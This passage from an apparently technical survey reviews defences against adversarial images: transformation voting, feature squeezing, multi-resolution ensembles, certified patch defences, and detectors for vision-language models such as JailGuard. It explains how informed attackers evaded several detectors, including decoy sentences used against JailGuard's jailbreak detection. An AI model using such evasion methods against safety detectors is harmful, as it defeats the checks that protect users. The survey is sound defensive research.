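| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Before retraining, the network's accuracy at the two highest noise levels was close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so it was barely using the image. An attacker cannot steer such a network towards a chosen class, which explains the 0% success rate, but the network is also too inaccurate to be useful.

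The figures after retraining fit the argument less well. With the heaviest noise, attacks on the retrained network succeeded on only 12.3% of images, so it kept much of its resistance, and its clean accuracy was 56.7%. Retraining had made the network less sensitive to the noise but not fully invariant to it. Training on noisy images may also have changed how the network responds to small perturbations in general, which the argument leaves out.

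There is another gap between the third and fourth steps. Retraining makes the model's predictions consistent under the transformation for ordinary images, but the fourth step requires this for attacked images too. In principle, the transformation could leave a model's predictions unchanged on clean images and change them only on attacked ones, which Gao and colleagues name as one aim for future defences. But an informed attacker will look for a perturbation that still works after the transformation.

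Gao and colleagues also applied the argument to DiffPure, a defence from 2022 that adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The noise makes the classifier's answers less consistent, and removing it makes them consistent again. If the removal were perfect, the defended model would behave the same as the original. They could not test this, because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware. They noted that DiffPure's own evaluation used only 100 attack steps, fewer than some much simpler defences had required.

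### Several resolutions in one input

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, went back to random transformations with a different way of combining them. Instead of classifying each view separately and taking a vote, they give all the views to one network at once. For a CIFAR image of 32×32 pixels, the procedure is:

1. Make four copies, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across.
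2. Add random noise to each, enlarge it to 32 pixels and add noise again. Also shift it by up to three pixels and vary its contrast and colour slightly.
3. Stack the four copies into a single input with 12 values per pixel instead of three.
4. Run the stack through the network once, take a prediction from many of its layers, and combine the predictions.

The idea for this defence came from the human eye, which makes small, constant movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution. The defence uses several layers of the network because experiments showed that an attack that fools the final layer often leaves the earlier ones mostly right. For example, when an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still produce largely dog-like signals.

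CrossMax combines the layers' scores while limiting the influence of any one layer. Suppose three layers give "cat" scores of 2, 1 and 0, and "dog" scores of 0, 0 and 9. Averaging gives 1 for cat and 3 for dog, so a single fooled layer decides the outcome. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which leaves 0, 0 and −9 for cat, and −2, −1 and 0 for dog. It then subtracts each class's highest score, which is 0 for both here, and takes the median for each class. Cat wins because its median is 0 and dog's is −1.

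Fort and Lakshminarayanan report about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was comparable with that of the best published defences, even though the network had not trained on adversarial images. Adding a little adversarial training raised the figures to about 78% and 51%. The perturbations that fooled the network also tended to look like the attacker's chosen class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a sign of real robustness, since robust networks often have this property.

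### The re-test of the multi-resolution defence

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its inventors' public code. The resulting model is weaker than the largest models in the original paper, which were not public. The researchers applied stronger attacks in stages, each on 100 test images with the same limit of 8/255.

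| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Taking the better of two attacks for each image brought accuracy down to 10.9% and 13.6%.

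The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average when computing the attack. CrossMax selects one layer's score for each class, so the gradient depends on very few layers at a time, and the selection keeps changing as the attack proceeds. With a plain average, every layer contributes to the gradient. Perturbations computed this way also fooled the real system, which still used CrossMax, so CrossMax had mostly been making them harder to find.

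Zhang and colleagues also show that an existing check would have exposed the problem. The tester replaces the network's last layer with one that guarantees every image has an adversarial version within the limit, and then runs the attack. An adequate attack should succeed every time, but the one from the original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time.

Their first attempt contained an error of its own. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the perturbation limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the perturbations could therefore reach 160/255. The first version reported accuracy near zero. The figures above come from the corrected version, for which the team saved the attacked images and checked them with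 a separate program.

In his own preliminary test, Fort kept to the limit and measured accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. His result doesn't contradict the 13.6%, because he used a stronger model that combined all 54 layers. But it is less than half of the 48% in the original paper. He also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures, because the changed image misleads people too. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people chose the attacker's class. This is weak evidence, because he used only two small images and restricted the choice of classes. Zhang and colleagues also found that only some of their perturbations resembled anything.

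At the same limit on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks in the 2022 comparison kept 45% to 47% accuracy under attack, about four times that of the public version of the multi-resolution defence. Their clean accuracy was seven or eight points lower. Zhang and colleagues say only three approaches have held up: adversarial training, methods that prove a limit on what an attack can do, and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing also takes a vote over random copies of the image, often 1,000 or more. But the network trains on noisy images and the noise follows a known distribution, so the size of the majority gives a guarantee that holds with high probability against any attack below a certain size.

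## Detecting an attack by comparing answers before and after a transformation

The defences described so far try to classify an attacked image correctly. A defender can also use transformations just to detect the attack. The defender runs the model on the image before and after a transformation and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. The operator can then reject the image, block whoever sent it or, if the classifier is steering a drone, send the drone home.

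### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) built a detector of this kind for image classifiers. They reason that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more ways to alter them. Their "squeezers" remove some of this detail. One rounds colour values to reduce the colour depth, as Guo and colleagues did to correct attacked images. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as 2×2 pixels. Non-local smoothing searches a wider area for similar patches and averages them.

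The detector compares the classifier's probabilities for the original image x and the squeezed image s(x):

score = Σ |pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(s(x))|, summed over all classes i

The score is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and 2 if each set has all its probability on a different class. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score and raises an alarm if that score exceeds a threshold.

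A made-up example has three classes (cat, dog and fox) and two photographs of a cat, one of which an attacker has altered:

| Version | Clean photograph | Score | Attacked photograph | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | – | 0.04, 0.95, 0.01 | – |
| Fewer colours | 0.86, 0.10, 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30, 0.66, 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Smoothed | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 | 1.58 |

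The final scores are 0.30 and 1.58, so a threshold of 1.2 separates the two photographs. Reducing the colours alone would not have exposed the attack. Colour reduction works best against small changes to many pixels, and median smoothing against large changes to a few. The drawback of using the highest score is that a clean image is judged by whichever squeezer damages it most.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of a sample of clean images exceed it. They need no attacked images to do this. Handwritten digits hardly change when squeezed, so the MNIST threshold is 0.0029, and a shift of 0.15 percentage points from one class to another raises an alarm. The ImageNet threshold is 1.2128, so the classifier can go from 100% "cat" to 40% "cat" and 60% "dog", a score of 1.2, without raising an alarm.

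The detection rates below are for attackers who did not know about the detector, and count only attacks that fooled the classifier.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, median | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, median, non-local | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, median, non-local | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The false alarm rate on ImageNet is above 5% because Xu and colleagues set the threshold on one half of the images and measured the rates on the other half.

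Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 91% of the images from each Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 43% of those from fast gradient sign and 64% from its iterated version. Six of the nine ImageNet attacks were Carlini-Wagner variants, which raises the average. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 21% of the fast gradient sign images and 55% of the iterated ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that it misses these older attacks because they make larger perturbations.

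### False alarms as the cost on clean images

If the detector raises no alarm, the system returns the classifier's answer for the original image, so squeezing causes no new misclassifications. Using median smoothing as a correction instead would have lowered ImageNet accuracy from 69.7% to 65.4%. The detector does raise false alarms, and an operator who rejects every flagged image would turn away about one clean ImageNet photograph in 12.

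Most images that reach a real system are probably clean, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a is the share of images that are attacked, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

d·a / (d·a + f·(1 − a))

If one image in a thousand is attacked, 100,000 images include 100 attacked images and 99,900 clean ones. The last two rows use higher thresholds, which Xu and colleagues chose to compare their detector with another at the same false-alarm rate.

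| Dataset | False-alarm rate | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.98% | 98 | 3,976 | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93% | 85 | 4,925 | 1.7% |
| ImageNet | 8.33% | 86 | 8,322 | 1.0% |
| MNIST, higher threshold | 0.40% | 79 | 400 | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, higher threshold | 1.28% | 62 | 1,279 | 4.6% |

On ImageNet, 99 out of 100 alarms would be false. For half of them to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly a hundredth of the measured rate. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks. On CIFAR-10, it would miss 38 of the 100 attacks instead of 15, and more than 95% of alarms would still be false.

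### Attackers who get past the comparison

An attacker who knows about the detector needs an image that the classifier gets wrong in the same way before and after squeezing. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, produced such images for an early version of feature squeezing, which used colour reduction and median smoothing. Their attack followed the classifier's gradients on both the image and its smoothed copy. Colour reduction rounds pixel values, and rounding has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the gradient calculation. They restarted the attack from many random points and kept only images that fooled the classifier and scored below the detector's threshold, which was then 0.3076.

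The attack succeeded on every image in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for clean images, so they were less suspicious than clean images by the detector's measure. The perturbations had to be about three times as large as without the detector, but on CIFAR-10 the typical change was still only 3/255 per value.

Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their own MNIST classifier with the much lower threshold of 0.0029. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong answer would do, and on 24% to 44% when the attacker wanted a specific one. Many of the altered digits were hard to recognise. When the team clipped the perturbations to a maximum change of 0.3, success fell to 1% or less. But the attack had minimised Euclidean size, not maximum change, so clipping probably made its results less effective, and an attack that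 kept to the limit from the start might well do better. The team did not repeat the test on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where the much higher thresholds should make the attacker's task easier.

Randomly varying the detector's cut-off, the brightness at which a pixel rounds to white instead of black, reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. The rate rose to 46.5% when the attacker allowed for three different cut-offs at once, though the perturbations became even larger.

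An attacker may not need to know about the detector to evade it. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran standard attacks with stronger settings against the final version of the detector. The original tests used a Carlini-Wagner margin of 10. This margin controls how far the attack pushes an image into the wrong class. Raising it to 40 on MNIST increased the success rate of untargeted attacks from 0% to 87%, and raising it to 50 on CIFAR-10 increased the rate from 32% to 96%. An image deep inside the wrong class tends to stay there after squeezing, so the answers before and after squeezing agree.

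Sharma and Chen's perturbations are larger than most tests allow, although they describe the visual distortion as minimal. The largest change per image averaged 33/255 in the 96% result. With a limit of about 18/255, iterated fast gradient sign got past the CIFAR-10 detector every time. The results show that the original tests were too weak, but not how well the detector would do at the usual limit of 8/255.

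Attackers can evade any detector that relies on fixed transformations by making images that still fool the classifier after those transformations. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021) propose using a "defense perturbation" that lets the same transformations expose these images. They report that this works on ImageNet classifiers. An attacker who knew of the defense perturbation could presumably try to make images that withstand it too.

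Nesti and colleagues also describe adversarial images that fool several networks at once. Such images threaten systems that compare or vote on the answers from different networks, instead of the answers for different copies of an image.

### Comparing sentences by meaning

A vision-language model answers in sentences, and two sentences can differ in every word and still mean the same thing. A detector therefore has to compare meanings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, do this for attacks that make a model produce harmful content or carry out the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Their detector, JailGuard, handles both text and images. For an image, it works as follows:

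1. Make eight altered copies, each by random rotation, blurring or a reduction in the number of colours.
2. Get the model's answer for each copy.
3. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar each pair of answers is.
4. For each answer, scale its similarities to all eight answers so that they add up to 1.
5. Compare these eight profiles using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ Q(k)·log(Q(k)/R(k)), which is zero when two profiles Q and R are identical.
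6. Raise an alarm if any pair of profiles has a divergence of at least 0.025, or if every answer is a refusal.

If two of three answers mean exactly the same and the third has a similarity of 0.9 to them, the largest divergence is about 0.005 and there is no alarm. If the third answer's similarity is 0.5, the largest divergence is about 0.22, nearly nine times the threshold. A single answer that deviates this much is enough to raise the alarm, whereas it would lose a majority vote.

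The image tests used MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model, with 400 attacked and 600 clean images. Half of the attacked images had an adversarial perturbation, and the other half contained harmful words as visible text. JailGuard detected 88.25% of the attacks, and 74% of its alarms were for real attacks. That implies about 124 false alarms, or 20.7% of the clean images. At these rates, if one image in a thousand were attacked, only about one alarm in 235 would be for a real attack. These results may be slightly optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mix of transformations using 70% of the images on which they report results. Random cropping alone detected 72.5% of attacks, the lowest rate of the ten image transformations tested.

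Many of the false alarms come from open-ended requests. A model asked to suggest names for a group chat may give different names every time, even if nobody has tampered with the input. Using more copies increases false alarms, because each copy is another chance for a deviating answer. Going from two copies to 32 raised the detection rate for images from 60% to 100%, but for most transformations overall accuracy peaked at six to 14 copies and then fell.

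Zhang and colleagues tested an informed attacker only on text. JailGuard alters sentences more heavily if they contain words that the prompt repeats often, so the attacker added harmless decoy sentences full of those words. This lowered the detection rate by at most six points. The attacker did not try to find a prompt that gave consistent answers across the altered copies, which would have been equivalent to He's attack on feature squeezing.

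### Sending only suspicious images to the costlier steps

A false alarm matters less if it only triggers another check. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses this idea against attacks that make a model describe an image wrongly. It makes ten altered copies of the image using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. At first it runs only the model's vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and compares the copies' numbers with the original's. If they are similar enough on average, the model describes the original image as usual.

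About 95% of clean images pass this early check. For the rest, the model describes the original and all ten copies, and the system compares the descriptions using JailGuard's method. Roughly another 1% of clean images pass this second check. If the descriptions disagree, a larger language model combines them into one.

Kadvil and colleagues tested three small vision-language models with perturbations of up to 16/255. The last three columns show the share of attacked images detected.

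| Model | False alarms | MF-ii | MixAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 4.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0% | 98.7% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

For most of the attacked images that the detector missed, the attack had barely changed the description. With LLaVA, about 57% of alarms were real when 5% of images were attacked. If one image in a thousand were attacked, about 2.4% of alarms would be real, which is no better than feature squeezing on MNIST.

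With this defence, a false alarm slows processing instead of causing a clean image to be rejected. A clean image that passes the early check takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 without the defence, and one that goes through every step takes 22.9. If attacks are rare, the average would be about 2.9 seconds per image. SmoothVLM, a voting defence that processes every image in full, takes 52.7 seconds. Descriptions of clean images matched human-written captions as closely with the defence as without it.

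However, the thresholds depend on the kind of image. When Kadvil and colleagues took thresholds set on one collection of photographs and applied them to another, the system still caught nearly all the attacks but raised more false alarms.

None of the three attacks was designed to evade VALD, but M-Attack uses random crops when computing its perturbation, and a version of VALD that used only crops did not help against it. The similarity between LLaVA's descriptions and the human captions was 0.36 with or without that defence, compared with 0.72 on clean images. The full mix of transformations raised it to 0.67, and blurring alone raised it to 0.71. This supports the view that attackers can make images survive a chosen transformation, and suggests that mixing transformations helps when the attacker has prepared for only one of them. Kadvil and colleagues did not test an attacker who prepared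 for all four transformations or who targeted the early check directly.

### Response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested their detector against attackers who knew about it. The detector works with models like CLIP, which score how well an image matches a given text. It scores each image against 70 general descriptions of animals, vehicles, food and so on, then repeats this for three copies altered with small shifts, mild blur and slight changes in contrast.

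It computes 43 numbers from these scores. Some describe how the original image's scores are spread across the categories, whether related descriptions get similar scores, and how far the scores are from those of typical clean images. Others measure how much the scores change between the original and the copies. A small neural network, trained on both clean and attacked images, then uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked.

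The detector caught 92.85% of projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught 74.1% when it used only the spread across categories. Adding the comparison with the altered copies raised this to 88.25%, the largest gain from any single addition.

For most tests, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report the probability that the detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. When the detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on, the probability was between 91% and nearly 100%, depending on the attack, dataset and model. It was at least 90% when the detector was trained only on projected gradient descent and tested on other attacks.

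When the attacks also took the detector into account, the average fell to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another set of photographs. Four detectors based on distances between images in the model's internal representation did worse, at 65% to 75%.

A detector with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of around 80% probably misses most attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for clean and attacked images, the 98.7% AUC measured on CIFAR-10 against an attacker unaware of the detector corresponds to catching 93% of attacks at that rate, close to the measured 92.85%. Under the same assumption, the 82.4% AUC measured against an attacker who knows about the detector and uses projected gradient descent corresponds to catching only about 37%.

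## Votes over partial images that provably withstand a patch

A detection rate or a robust accuracy holds only for attacks already tried. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer for a given image. Votes over partial images can provide a certificate if the attacker can alter only an adversarial patch, a small region whose pixels can take any values.

An attacker can print a patch and stick it on a real object, such as a stop sign. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a certified defence against such patches. It cites an earlier attack in which a 42×42-pixel patch, about 2% of a 299×299 image, reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0%. It also cites a practical defence whose accuracy fell to 14% when other researchers attacked it again.

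### A vote from every band

The defence splits the image into overlapping vertical bands:

1. Blank out everything except one band, b pixels wide.
2. Classify what is left, using a network trained on such bands.
3. Do the same for every possible starting column. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so an image 224 pixels wide has 224 bands.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

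The blanked pixels get a value that no real colour has, so the network can distinguish a hidden area from a black one. Each band counts as a vote for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, so it can count for several classes or none. Allowing abstentions helps a lot on handwritten digits, where many bands are entirely black, but makes little difference on photographs.

### The lead that a patch cannot overturn

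A band touches a patch m pixels wide if the band starts in one of the patch's m columns or in one of the b − 1 columns just before them. The patch therefore touches at most m + b − 1 bands. The other bands contain no part of the patch, so their votes stay the same.

In the worst case, every touched band had voted for the leading class and now votes for the runner-up. Each such switch takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. The patch cannot change the result if

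lead > 2 · (m + b − 1)

For an image 224 pixels wide, with bands 19 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, the patch touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. The lead must therefore exceed 100 votes.

| Votes on the clean image | Lead | Worst case with the patch | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 to 40 | 130 | 120 to 90 | Yes |
| 150 to 60 | 90 | 100 to 110 | No |

A lead of exactly 100 becomes a tie in the worst case. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class listed first, so a lead of 100 is enough for a class listed before its rivals.

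The image in the second row may still be safe, because an attacker would need a single patch that flips all or nearly all of the 50 votes it can reach, and such a patch may not exist.

The proof only requires counting the votes the attacker can affect, which in this example are about 22% of the total. It makes no assumption about the network, the content of the patch or what the attacker knows. It also doesn't require errors on different bands to be independent, which matters because errors on copies of one image tend to occur together.

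Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence both classifies correctly and certifies. Robust accuracy against any patch of the stated size can't be lower than certified accuracy.

The shape of the visible region affects how many votes a patch can influence. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with an 8×8-pixel image and a 3×3 patch. Four visible pixels chosen at random have a 46% chance of including at least one from the patch, compared with 25% for a 2×2 block. Adjacent pixels also show more of an object than scattered ones. Bands gave slightly higher certified accuracy than square blocks on small photographs, and considerably higher accuracy on digits.

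### Band width and clean accuracy

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used bands 25 pixels wide and certified against patches of 42×42 pixels. Clean accuracy was 44.6% and certified accuracy was 13.9%. The clean accuracy is more than 30 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50, about three times the loss from Guo's thirty crops. A narrow band, like a small crop, cuts through objects and hides their surroundings.

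The certified accuracy of 13.9% is almost the same as the practical defence's 14% accuracy under the new attack. The practical defence had much higher clean accuracy, at 71%, but a stronger attack could push its 14% lower.

The table shows how the width of the bands affects clean accuracy and certified accuracy against 5×5-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide. The third column gives the widest patch that even a unanimous vote could withstand, ignoring ties. This limit follows from the certificate, because the lead can't be more than 32 votes.

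| Band width | Bands touched | Widest patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 5 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

Narrower bands extend the certificate to wider patches but lower clean accuracy. Reducing the width from 11 pixels to 4 raises certified accuracy by 13 points and lowers clean accuracy by 8. Below 4 pixels, both fall because the bands show too little of the image for reliable votes. At 11 pixels, certification requires a nearly unanimous vote, which 45% of images still receive.

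### Vision transformers as the voters

The vote depends on how well the network classifies an image from a narrow band. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) keeps the voting rule but replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A transformer cuts the image into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. Every layer can compare any token with any other, and the transformer can drop the tokens of squares that are completely hidden. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and needs many layers to connect distant parts, so it uses much of its computation on blank areas.

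The certified accuracies below are for ImageNet and a patch of 32×32 pixels, about 2% of the image. ViT-S is a small transformer and ViT-B is a medium-sized one.

| Network and band width | Clean, undefended | Clean, with the vote | Certified | Time for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 19 pixels | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S, 19 pixels | 79.9% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
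| ViT-B, 19 pixels | 81.8% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| ViT-B, 37 pixels | 81.8% | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 s |
| ViT-B, 19 pixels, every tenth band | 81.8% | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

The vote lowers clean accuracy by about 25 points with the ResNet-50 and 12.5 with ViT-B. Doubling the band width reduces the loss to 8.6 points and, unlike on CIFAR-10, barely changes certified accuracy. The patch now touches 68 bands instead of 50, but the wider bands are right more often, so the winning class's lead grows by about as much as the certificate requires. The largest patch that a unanimous vote can withstand still shrinks from 93 pixels to 75.

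Skipping nine bands out of ten does little harm because neighbouring bands show almost the same part of the image. It makes the vote about ten times faster, but the vote still takes more than three times as long as the undefended ViT-B, which needs 0.95 seconds.

Later work improved the training and used larger networks. The highest certified accuracy among the band-voting results in Xiang's *patch defense leaderboard* is 45.4%, with 74.1% accuracy on clean images. Another entry has a lower certified accuracy of 41.7% but a higher clean accuracy of 78.6%.

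### Hiding the patch instead of outvoting it

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) shows the network nearly the whole image, hiding one square at a time. It places the squares so that at least one covers the entire patch, wherever the patch is. For a 32×32-pixel patch, its formula gives 36 masks of 64×64 pixels, in six rows and six columns. Neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart. A patch that sticks out to the right of one mask must start at least 33 pixels from that mask's left edge, so the next mask covers it.

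Each mask hides about 8% of the picture, so the network can use the remaining 92%, whereas a band of 19 pixels shows it only about 8%.

If the patch works, most of the 36 copies still contain it and give the attacker's answer. A majority vote would fail, so PatchCleanser examines the copies that disagree with the majority:

1. Classify all 36 masked copies. If they all agree, return their answer.
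2. Otherwise, take a copy whose answer differs from the majority's and classify it again with each of the 36 masks added on top of the first. If all 36 answers match the copy's own, return that answer.
3. If they do not, discard the copy and test the next one that disagrees.
4. If no dissenting copy passes, return the majority's answer.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a photograph of a panda "gibbon". Of the 36 masked copies, 34 give "gibbon", one gives "panda" and one gives "lemur". The mask on the "panda" copy covers the patch, so a second mask only hides a little more of a clean picture, and the answer stays "panda" for all 36 second masks. The "lemur" copy still contains the patch. When one of the second masks covers it, the answer changes to "panda", so the defence discards "lemur". The defence returns "panda", even though 34 copies gave "gibbon".

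### The certificate for two masks

Xiang and colleagues prove that the defence gives the right answer for every possible patch if the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The two masks may coincide, so the condition also includes each mask on its own. With 36 masks, there are 36 · 37 / 2 = 666 combinations to check.

The proof covers the three ways in which the defence can return an answer:

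- The copies cannot all agree on a wrong answer, because one mask covers the patch and that copy is right.
- A dissenting copy with a wrong answer must still contain the patch, since the network would otherwise have been right. One of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right answer, so the copy fails the test.
- If the majority is wrong, the copy with the patch covered is among the dissenters. It passes the test, so the defence never falls back on the majority.

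On ImageNet, PatchCleanser lowered a vision transformer's clean accuracy by 0.9 points, from 84.8% to 83.9%, and achieved a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Band voting lowered the same architecture's clean accuracy by 8.6 to 12.5 points.

Clean accuracy stays high because classifying a clean image seldom depends on any one small square. All 36 masked copies usually produce the same answer as the undefended network, and the defence returns it. If a mask hides something essential, such as an animal's head, that copy may produce a wrong answer, but the defence accepts it only if it stays the same under all 36 second masks. Otherwise, the defence returns the majority answer. With bands, every vote is based on a small fragment, and no copy shows the whole object.

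An image is certified only if all 666 combinations are classified correctly, which is much harder than classifying the clean image correctly. This is why certified accuracy is about 22 points lower than clean accuracy. Certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for patches of 64×64 pixels. For patches of 112×112, a quarter of the image, it is 20.5%, while clean accuracy is still above 80%.

PatchCleanser takes about 0.67 seconds per image in its standard form. A version with fewer, larger masks takes 0.08 seconds and has nearly the same clean accuracy, 82.7%, but only 44.3% certified accuracy.

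### The size of the patch and the image that arrives

The defender has to assume a maximum patch size before choosing PatchCleanser's masks. If the real patch is larger, there may be no mask that covers it, and the proof no longer applies. Overestimating the size is safer. Xiang and colleagues found that this hardly affects clean accuracy, although certified accuracy gradually falls as the overestimate grows.

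Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. On a sample of 500 images, it was 68.2% against a single square covering 1% of the image and 49.8% against any rectangle covering up to 1%, including strips that span the image's full width. It was 45.8% against two separate 1% squares.

In band voting, the lead determines how large a patch the vote can withstand, so the method doesn't need an assumed patch size. With the lead of 130 votes in the example above, no patch up to 46 pixels wide can succeed.

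Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels, but a system in use may receive an image that already contains a patch. Band voting can still issue a certificate for such an image. If the lead on the received image exceeds 100, no change to one 32-pixel patch can alter the answer, including removing the attacker's patch. The original image would therefore have given the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong if the network misclassifies the original.

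Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that two-mask certification fails on any image where a patch has changed the undefended network's answer. The mask that covers the patch changes the answer back, so it differs from the answer for the unmasked image, and the condition for a certificate is not met. PatchCleanser still returns the right answer, but the operator has no proof that it is right for that image.

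MRCert closes this gap by testing combinations of up to four masks. On ImageNet, again with 32×32-pixel patches, Zhou and colleagues compared it with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and with a band-voting method. The last column shows the share of clean images that remain certified and correct whatever patch the attacker adds.

| Defence | Clean | Certified | Certified even after a patch |
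|---|---|---|---|
| Band voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The figures in the last column are low because their condition is much stricter. With bands of 19 pixels, an attacker can shorten the lead by up to 100 votes, and the remaining lead must still exceed 100, so the clean image needs a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224.

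In a test with real attacks on 500 images, MRCert gave a correct answer and a certificate for 24.8% of the images on which the patch had fooled the undefended network. PatchCURE certified none of these, but it was correct on 62.2% of all the patched images, compared with 49.0% for MRCert.

A defender may also settle for a guarantee that every successful patch will raise an alarm. Xiang and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind, Minority Reports, with their own masks. It reached 74.3% certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy fell to the same 74.3%. When its clean accuracy was about 84%, it certified roughly 60% of images, no more than PatchCleanser. An attacker can also stop such a detector from answering at all by triggering the alarm every time.

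### The best results of 2025 and 2026

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with one label. It extended the method to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

PatchCleanser needs a network that can classify images correctly with two squares blanked out, and its inventors had trained theirs on images with random squares removed. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) improved this training and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 64.9% against a 2% patch, with a clean accuracy of 82.4%.

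*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure of 75.5%, with 84.5% on clean images. It uses one round of masks, placed so that at least six of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions on the masked copies differ, it returns the class that appears exactly six times, or the majority class if there is no such class.

However, the theorems in *CertMask* concern only the placement of the masks, not the rule for combining the answers, which a patch could in principle defeat. Suppose the six copies of a dog image in which a mask covers the patch give "dog", one other copy also gives "dog", and the patch makes all the rest give "cat". "Dog" then has seven votes instead of six, so the rule returns the majority's answer, "cat". Unlike the 64.9%, the 75.5% is therefore not a guaranteed minimum.

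CertMask's claimed saving in computation also depends on the settings. Its formula gives 1,176 masks for a 2% patch, while PatchCleanser needs 36 when the predictions for all the masked copies of a clean image agree.

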